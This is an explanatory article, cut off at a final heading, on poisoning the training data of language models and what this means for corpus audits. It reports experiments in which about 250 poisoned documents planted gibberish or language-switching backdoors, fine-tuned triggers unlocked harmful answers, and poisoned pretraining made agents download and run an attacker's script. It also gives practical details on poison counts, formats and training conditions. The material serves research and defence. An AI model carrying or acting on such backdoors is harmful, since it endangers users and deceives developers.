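# Small numbers of poisoned documents and what they demand of training-corpus audits

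## Poisoned documents, backdoors and the purpose of a corpus audit

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers. They only need to place material where the developer will later collect it, designed so that the trained model picks up a behaviour the attacker wants. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov described poisoning attacks on support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier, in 2012. Poisoning matters more for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anybody can write.

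A corpus audit is an examination of training data meant to support a claim about what the data does or does not contain. Auditors look for private information, copyrighted books and leaked test questions, among other things. Poison is harder to find than any of these because someone may have hidden it deliberately. The difficulty depends on how much poison an attacker needs, and experiments published in 2025 changed the usual estimate of that amount.

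### How developers assemble a training corpus

A language model's training has two broad phases. The first, pretraining, uses most of the computing. During this phase, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text called the corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Many developers don't publish their pretraining data, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. The institute started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page and discarded the formatting code, which left 252.6 billion documents.

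The team next filtered out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or stuffed with common spam phrases, and then pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. This removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion. Two thirds of the remaining pages were exact copies of others. The team removed those copies, then near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and finally long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion web documents.

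The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how much of each kind of text the model will train on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, trained many small models on different blends, and used their scores to predict a good blend for the large ones. They also repeated the pages with the best quality scores, up to seven times, and left out many of the worst. They added scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics and Wikipedia to the web pages. The full pool held 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. The pretraining mix drawn from it held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, and about three quarters of those tokens were web text. Shorter stages followed, including one of 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question-answering.

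Programs make almost every decision in this pipeline, applying a rule or a score to billions of pages. People write the rules and look at samples. A planted page that happens to score well for quality may be repeated several times in training, so the number of poisoned documents the model is trained on can differ from the number the attacker wrote.

Corpora keep growing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the institute's previous corpus, which had 3.90 trillion tokens in 3.08 billion documents. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion training tokens for a model that its developers call mid-scale.

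Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million worked examples for fine-tuning, roughly one for every 1,700 documents in the pretraining mix. They used 200,000 prompts for training on preferences between pairs of answers, and about 105,000 for reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model generates is scored. They also checked this data more closely, running test cases against the code in the examples, verifying that answers followed their instructions, and discarding incomplete chains of reasoning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) write that commercial developers often curate and manually verify their post-training data, whereas pretraining sets are to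 some degree unverifiable because of their size. Closer checks can still miss poisoned examples, because much post-training data comes from outside contractors or public collections, and millions of examples are more than a few people can read.

### Backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker has written or altered to change what a model learns. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a situation.

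In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, which is a harmless example of a backdoor. Pretraining could teach this because it trains the model to predict what comes next. German seldom follows English in ordinary text, but if a set of documents contains a rare phrase that German always follows, a model that learns the association predicts those documents better. Its predictions on other text don't get worse, because the phrase appears nowhere else. A malicious attacker would want the phrase to trigger something harmful, such as compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

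Some poisoning involves no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also planted dialogues that favoured one brand over another or gave a wrong answer to a factual comparison, and the models they trained on this data learned the bias. Anyone who asked about the topic could encounter it, so such an attack can affect more users than a backdoor but is also easier to discover by accident.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Developers test a model by scoring its answers to large sets of questions, and a backdoored model answers those questions like any other. In one of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. With the trigger in the prompt, up to 100% of responses were gibberish. Without it, the researchers could not distinguish the poisoned models' output from that of clean models by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according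 to a language model. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that no backdoor exists, because the attacker has picked a trigger that will not be in the benchmark.

Guessing the trigger is not a practical alternative. Even a string of just ten lowercase letters has about 141 trillion possible forms, and a close guess usually gives the tester no sign of a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tested their German-switching models on phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it, the models generally continued in English.

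The training data is a more promising place to look for a backdoor, because the attacker had to plant documents containing the trigger there. The trigger is therefore in the data before anyone types it into the model.

### Counts and percentages

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in a corpus. The poisoning rate is the share of all the training data that is poisoned, measured in either tokens or documents. These two shares can differ widely. In the Olmo 3 pool, for example, scientific PDFs make up about 1% of the documents and 10% of the tokens, because papers are longer than web pages.

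Until 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data mostly stated the threat as a fraction of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a budget of 0.1%, or one billion tokens of the attacker's choice for every trillion tokens of training data. Researchers used fractions partly because earlier work had estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter, and multiplying that by Wikipedia's share of a typical corpus gives a fraction of the whole. It also seemed intuitive that a fixed amount of poisoned text would matter less in a larger corpus.

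The experiments by Zhang and colleagues could not have exposed a problem with the assumption, because they trained models of all five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same amount of data, 100 billion tokens. They varied the poisoning rate and found that at 0.001% the gibberish attack still worked after post-training. But in a corpus of fixed size, cutting the rate to a tenth also cuts the number of poisoned documents to a tenth, so the results can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. Work on post-training had a similar gap. Some studies reported absolute numbers, including one of a 2023 attack that needed only 100 poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues note that none of the studies they review tested what happens when the mixture of clean and poisoned data changes.

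The percentage assumption implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and an attacker who must poison 0.1% of them needs 12 million. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and the attacker needs 260 million. Real corpora are much larger than the rule suggests, as the table shows. The table converts tokens into documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiments.

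| Training data | Tokens | 0.1% of the tokens | The same in documents | Share of tokens in 250 such documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' experiments | 100 billion | 100 million | about 60,000 | 0.00042% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.90 trillion | 3.9 billion | about 2.3 million | 0.000011% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 5.9 billion | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 trillion | 20.7 billion | about 12.3 million | 0.000002% |

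Planting millions of documents that all survive filtering and deduplication would be difficult. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest models would therefore be the safest, and every increase in data would make them safer. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the 2025 experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls this assumption unrealistic because it leads to experiments with amounts of poison that would probably never exist in reality.

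There was also reason to doubt that dilution would protect large models, because they see more clean text but also learn more from each example. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. An auditor looking for 250 documents in the Olmo 3 mix would be looking for roughly one in 15 million (see the last column of the table).

### What a corpus audit is for

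People want an audit for poisoning to show that nobody has planted a hidden behaviour in the model through its training data. An auditor can estimate what fraction of a corpus is spam by reading a random sample, but a claim that nobody planted anything also covers every document outside the sample. This difference hardly mattered when attackers were assumed to need a certain percentage of the corpus. If an attacker needed one document in a thousand, a sample of several thousand would very probably contain a few. If a small fixed number of documents is enough, however large the corpus, the auditor can no longer rely on a sample that size to contain any of them.

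The claim also depends on the auditor having the right corpus. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) sorts language models by how much an outsider can see. Users of a closed model can send prompts and read the replies, but the developer keeps the training data. Open-weight models come with their parameters and, at best, a partial account of their data. Open-source models, in the sense used here, also come with the data and the training recipe, but even these may not ensure that the auditor has the right corpus.

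An outsider who repeats a published training recipe cannot confirm that the developer used the published data and nothing else. Computers round numbers as they add them, and different hardware adds them in a different order, so a second training run on the same data ends with slightly different parameters. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, point out that this leaves room for undisclosed data or a backdoor. Existing methods for verifying a training run give only probabilistic assurance and may miss an addition of a few data points. The Gensyn team instead fixes the order of every calculation, so that anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. The team trained a model of about 1.6 billion parameters this way. The method can establish which documents went into a model but not whether any of them were poisoned, because a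 training step that includes a poisoned document can be replayed as exactly as any other.

An auditor has two ways to answer that second question. The first is content review, which judges a document by its text. The reviewer may be a person, a statistical filter or another language model. All three are already used in ordinary data preparation, mostly to improve quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a manual inspection of code data that found files in binary format and files that were mostly numbers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes fine-tuning existing language models to score web pages and keeping only those in the top category. Content review doesn't require knowing who wrote a document, which is often impossible to find out on the web. But it can only catch poison that differs from honest text in a way the reviewer can detect. Zhang and colleagues expected several of their own poisoned documents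 to pass most filters, because the documents were in plain English and had none of the defects that filters look for. They also considered it virtually impossible to verify individual documents manually at the scale of a pretraining corpus.

The second means is provenance control, which admits, limits, verifies or removes documents according to their source and history. It relies on a record of where each document came from, when it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. Simple versions are already common. The JoyAI developers block known malicious web domains, and the OLMo 2 team dropped all code from repositories with fewer than two stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. Because such rules ignore what a document says, they can stop a poisoned document that no reader would have found suspicious, provided that the record is accurate and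 the attacker has not got into a trusted source. The OLMo 2 rule was meant to improve code quality, and an attacker could get two stars without much difficulty.

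## The 2025 experiments: about 250 documents at every corpus size tested

Souly and colleagues released their experiments on 9 October 2025. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, they kept the number fixed and varied the amount of clean data. They did this while training new models, partway through an existing model's pretraining, and while fine-tuning finished chat models.

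### Training 72 models from scratch

The largest experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest, so model size and the amount of clean data increased together. If the largest model needs no more poisoned documents than the smallest, the amount of clean data may not matter, or clean data may dilute the poison while the larger model compensates by learning faster. To vary the amount of clean data without changing model size, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data.

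This gave eight combinations of model and corpus. For each one, the researchers trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Because training is noisy, they ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to measure then, because a model that has not yet had safety training will often continue a harmful request with or without a trigger.

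To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of clean text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If p₁ is the probability of the first token in a text, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on up to the last token, p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 30, the text has a perplexity of 30. Fluent prose scores low because many of its words are easy to predict from the words before them, and random tokens score high. In Anthropic's charts, the perplexity of continuations without the trigger stays at or below about 50 for the smallest model and about 30 for the others.

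Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded. The threshold is based on a judgement about text quality rather than a statistical test. The exact cutoff makes little difference to the main result, because the successful attacks ended far above it.

### 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded

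None of the models learned a reliable backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but all of them did from 250 and from 500. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size at the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about twice the length expected from the recipe, probably because the models' tokenizer split the random multilingual fragments into smaller pieces. At that length, 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. This gives a poisoning rate of 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion. The table gives the rate for each corpus. Its last column shows roughly how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on when its response to the trigger began to change sharply, estimated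 from Anthropic's charts.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents seen before the sharp rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.0070% | about 150 to 250 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 150 to 250 |
| 600 million, double data | 24 billion | 0.0018% | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion, half data | 20 billion | 0.0021% | about 100 to 200 |
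| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 100 to 200 |
| 2 billion, double data | 80 billion | 0.0005% | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100 to 125 |

The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If the poisoning rate decided the outcome, it would have needed about 5,400 to match the rate in the smallest model's standard corpus. Its poisoning rate was also about a sixth of the 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues found a gibberish attack still worked. In their corpus of 100 billion tokens, that rate is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length used here. The two studies therefore differ much less in document count than in poisoning rate, although Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test by measuring the attack after post-training.

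The rows for the two smallest models are the best evidence about dilution, because only the amount of data changes at each model size. Four times as much clean text did not noticeably delay the attack. The comparison across model sizes covers a wider range of data, but model size changes too.

The results varied somewhat with model size. With 250 documents, the smallest model began responding to the trigger about three quarters of the way through training, and by the end the trigger raised its perplexity by about 240. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began responding after 55% to 60% of training, and their perplexity rose by 400 to 500. So the attack was weakest in the smallest model, where poison made up the largest share of the data. With 500 documents, the difference largely disappeared. All four sizes began responding between about a quarter and a little over half of the way through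 training, and their final increases were about 355 to 460.

Of the three counts tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, and the true minimum could be lower. The larger models began to respond after about 100 to 125 documents, so 100 may have been only slightly too few. For the smallest model, 250 was probably closer to the minimum.

It is also unclear whether the number of documents is what matters. The poisoned documents all followed the same design and had similar lengths, so the number of poisoned tokens rose roughly in proportion to the number of documents. An attacker might succeed with fewer, longer documents, or need more short ones. Anthropic raises the first possibility, noting that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make that page bigger.

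### Language switching in a partly trained model

Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Pythia because training large models from scratch is expensive. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many stages of training, so the researchers could resume pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point. They used the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. In each poisoned passage, they inserted the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

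Switching to German is in one respect a more demanding test than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing coherently in another language. It is also easy to score, since the attack success rate is the percentage of triggered prompts after which the model changes language.

The training program updates Pythia's parameters once after each batch of 1,024 passages. The researchers could therefore vary both how often poisoned batches appeared and how many poisoned passages each contained. In one set of runs, they trained for 300 batches at overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Reaching a given number of poisoned passages took fifty times as much text at the lowest rate as at the highest. Yet runs at different rates had similar attack success after the same number of poisoned passages.

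The researchers also varied how often poisoned batches appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch) and how much of each poisoned batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%). The spacing had little effect on the number of poisoned passages needed for the attack to work, but the attack needed more passages in total when each poisoned batch contained more poison.

Another test shows a more striking effect of density. The researchers took copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and gave each copy ten batches made entirely of poison, at the same learning rate. The last copy had seen about four times as much clean text as the first, but all three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference. Those four batches contained 4,096 poisoned passages, far more than 250. The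 two numbers are not directly comparable, because this test used a different behaviour and a different measure from the gibberish experiment. Still, thousands of passages went into a successful attack in the same study, so a few hundred documents can't be a universal requirement.

Poisoned documents on the web are unlikely to be this concentrated. If 250 of them were scattered at random over Pythia's full run of 143,000 batches, the chance that at least two would share a batch would be about one in five. Souly and colleagues also expect dense batches to be uncommon in realistic attacks.

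### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

For the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers switched to a backdoor with an obvious use for an attacker. They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions ending in the trigger paired with harmful answers. The full dataset ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers reported the median of five runs for each setting.

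The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even as the clean data grew by a factor of 100. The researchers always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the additional clean data consisted of ordinary instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated material does little to dilute the poison, but not what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

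A similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo helps to fill this gap. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train the model on English questions and answers, and poisoned some examples by adding the trigger to the question and giving the answer in German. Here the additional clean examples had the same form as the poisoned ones, but without the trigger and with answers in English, so they directly demonstrated the normal behaviour. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

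GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the backdoor for harmful requests, and the amount of clean data again had little effect. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

A later study supports the general finding but not the specific numbers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, but their backdoor never did with fewer than 750.

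### What "near-constant" means

The main finding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, is that the number of poisoned documents required did not increase with model or dataset size. The paper's title uses the more careful "near-constant", which fits the fine-tuning results better. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their data and found that the number depended slightly on dataset size in fine-tuning but not in the Pythia experiment.

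They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many formulas built from a permitted set of operations. From those that fitted closely enough, they chose a simple one. For the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, with b poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the result was

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b).

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for the number of examples needed to reach a success rate S gives

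b = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ) / ln(1/0.9).

Dataset size enters the formula only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. As a dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the natural logarithm of its size rises from 6.9 to 11.5, and the logarithm of that rises from 1.9 to 2.4. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 35 in 10,000 and 37 in 100,000. For a billion examples, far more than the researchers tested, it would give 43.

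These numbers are below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed. Rounding may account for the difference, because the formula is very sensitive to the 0.9. With 0.94 in its place, the three answers become 54, 59 and 63. The formula is therefore useful for showing how slowly the amount of poison an attack needs grows with dataset size, but not for calculating that amount. The corresponding formula for Llama shows the same slow growth. It also has a ceiling of 86%, although one of the poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

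For Pythia the formula was

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^b),

with no n in it at all. Here b appears to count batches made entirely of poison rather than individual documents: at b = 4 the formula gives 90%, which fits the experiment in which four such batches were enough. The absence of n is also less informative than it looks, since the clean data in that experiment varied only by a factor of about four.

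Souly and colleagues call their formulas trends rather than laws. They warn that many different functions look alike over the range they tested, that adding or removing a few data points can produce a different equation, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. Their selection rule also favoured formulas that included dataset size, so finding it in the fine-tuning equations is weak evidence that it matters. A real increase of five poisoned examples could also easily disappear in the variation between runs, because the researchers ran most of the GPT-3.5-turbo settings only two or three times, and some of those with 100,000 examples only once.

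Within the tested ranges, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs does not grow in proportion to the dataset. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, proportional growth would have raised that number a hundredfold.

### What changes the number

The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move after each batch, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. OpenAI's service lets customers adjust it through a multiplier, and Souly and colleagues tried values from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples. The language-switching attack passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16, but needed 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. To estimate a dangerous poison count, an auditor would therefore need to know how the developer trained the model as well as what was in the dataset.

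The order of the data also mattered, at least in fine-tuning. The attack on Llama worked best when the poison was spread evenly. Poison concentrated at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison concentrated at the end worked about as well as evenly spread poison if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant. Poison at the end failed when the researchers lowered the learning rate steadily during training, as developers often do, because by the time the model reached the poison, training was barely changing its parameters.

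The researchers were surprised that twenty poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning had some lasting effect but twenty at the end did not, even though no clean training followed them. They guess that the clean examples had already changed the model in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were placed after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. This is an exception to the main finding that the number needed does not grow with the amount of clean data. The Pythia copies showed no such effect, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

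An attacker who plants pages on the web has little control over the learning rate, which developers choose, or the order of the pretraining data, which they normally shuffle. Shuffling spreads the poison out. The count of 250 comes from runs in which the poison was spread evenly, so it applies best to that situation.

### Why the count might stay constant

Nobody has established why the required number changes so little. One hypothesis from Souly and colleagues is that larger models offset the extra clean text by learning more from each example. Earlier research found that larger models learn more efficiently and are easier to poison. The charts from the main experiment are consistent with this hypothesis, since the larger models responded after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report another consistent result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.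 They kept the corpus and poisoning rate fixed and found that attack success rose with model size. However, they measured success after post-training, and they suspect that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through that stage.

But this hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because dilution had little effect even when the model stayed the same. When Souly and colleagues gave a model four times as much clean text, or a hundred times as much in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed.

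Their other hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Each batch produces one gradient step, an adjustment to the model's parameters that builds on the previous one. A hundred poisoned documents in a hundred different batches contribute to a hundred steps, while the same documents in a single batch contribute to only one. This would explain why each poisoned document has less effect in dense batches. It would also explain why the total amount of clean data matters so little, since adding clean batches does not reduce the number of steps that involve poison.

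The researchers present this as a question for further work, and their results suggest that the number of steps is not fixed either. Pythia learned its backdoor in four steps when every passage in the batch was poisoned. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, each batch held a single example, and the model needed 50 to 90 steps on poisoned examples. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the amount of poison in each step probably matters as well as the number of steps.

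Neither hypothesis explains why the clean training between two poisoned documents doesn't undo what the model learned from the first. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples of what else should follow it. Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor when used alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone don't show whether the bad behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task as a whole. The clean examples show the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, which links the behaviour to the trigger.

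*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) is a theoretical study of how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoning rate rises, and it does not measure backdoors.

Dilution does affect other things a model learns, and any explanation has to account for this. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating some up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the same inserted text less well. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data as a protection, although dilution failed against backdoors.

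The number of repetitions and the increase in clean data were both similar to those in the poisoning experiments, so neither obviously explains the different results. The results may differ because of what the model has to learn. To recite a biography, it must retain many details while it continues to train on other biographies that could interfere with them. A simple backdoor requires one association with a string that appears nowhere else. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a trigger that also occurs in ordinary text might be easier to dilute than a rare string, and the constant count of poisoned documents would be partly due to the kind of trigger Souly and colleagues chose.

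## Which behaviours and models the small number holds for

The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one kind of backdoor, which makes a model output gibberish after a rare string, in models that had only been pretrained. People mostly use models that have also been post-trained, and an attacker would usually want something more useful than gibberish. Later experiments suggest that both differences affect how much poisoned data an attack needs.

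### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Once their language-switching backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, and attack success slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had arranged the poison in batches, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about the reason.

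They also trained a nearly finished copy of Pythia on five batches of only poisoned data, then on clean text for the last thousand or so batches of its original schedule. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop took longer than the last. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

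Both tests cover only roughly 1% of Pythia's full training run. The late copy also trained at the run's lowest learning rate, when clean text changes a model least. It remains unclear whether poison from early in pretraining would still work at the end if the model saw no more of it.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and built a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 German questions with English answers. This imitates safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. They used it on two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. About 100 of these question-answer pairs cut attack success to below 30%, though not to zero. In the poisoned Pythia models, the full set cut it to close to zero, whether or not the researchers first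 trained the models to follow instructions.

The developer in this simulation doesn't know the trigger but knows what the bad behaviour looks like. This assumption is realistic for harmful answers, which developers already train against, but less so for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Souly and colleagues did not put the gibberish models through any post-training, so they have not shown that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot.

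Souly and colleagues report in their appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, and they say in their discussion that they had not assessed realistic safety training. Some later work describes their results differently. Hu and colleagues, for instance, cite the study as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training.

The evidence that poisoning can survive later training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put their poisoned models through clean fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. They tested four attacks, each in separate models, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The poisoned documents were chats in the formats of five other chat models, since an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

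Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, one biased its answers to comparisons, and one made it repeat the whole prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not persist. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but a safety classifier rated them no less safe than clean models.

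Zhang and colleagues' gibberish chats were short, with a trigger followed by 256 bytes of random characters. If the chats averaged 200 to 400 tokens, the 0.001% that was enough for this attack would be 2,500 to 5,000 chats. Zhang and colleagues also tested a tenth of that rate, roughly 250 to 500 chats, but describe the attack as clearly effective only at 0.001% and above.

One explanation for these results is that post-training mainly removes behaviour it directly trains against. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, but ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model not to produce gibberish after an unknown string. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harmful-request attack may have failed because their models were too weak to learn it. Even with the trigger, the models often couldn't write a coherent harmful answer.

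*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) also counts against a simple rule. It found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining data.

### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining to a working agent, a model whose output a computer runs as commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could then change the script without modifying the model again.

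The researchers pretrained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens each. A language model wrote these documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles, so that the link between trigger and command would appear in many contexts.

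All the post-training data was clean. It consisted of roughly 150,000 fine-tuning examples, about 9,400 preference pairs on safety, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help. The models reacted almost equally often to paths from the poisoned documents and to new ones, so they had learned the general pattern.

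The researchers tested each model on about 1,000 prompts per trigger, with 32 attempts at each prompt. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that contained it. The table shows both measures after the last stage of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
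|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 better reflects what happens on a single encounter. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command about half the time with the ordinary string, but less than once in 50 attempts with the rare string.

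The two measures also show that the rare string worked on some prompts much more than others. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 1.8%, this gives about 44%. The observed 10.5% is much lower because the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts and varied between training runs.

The ordinary-string backdoor survived clean post-training, and fine-tuning made the model more likely to act on it. The 4-billion-parameter model's average Pass@32 was 30.2% before post-training, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%, and 92.0% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the chat format, which the model had to learn before it could act on the association. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model could have missed much of the danger. Without the trigger, the finished agents almost never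 produced the command, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The design of the poison mattered at least as much as its amount. The results in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose. When the same amount of poison was written as example conversations, Pass@32 for the 4-billion-parameter agent was only 3.2% with the ordinary string and zero with the rare one. A measured poison count therefore applies only to the attack design tested, and someone may find a design that needs fewer documents.

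### Why the agent experiment can't separate count from rate

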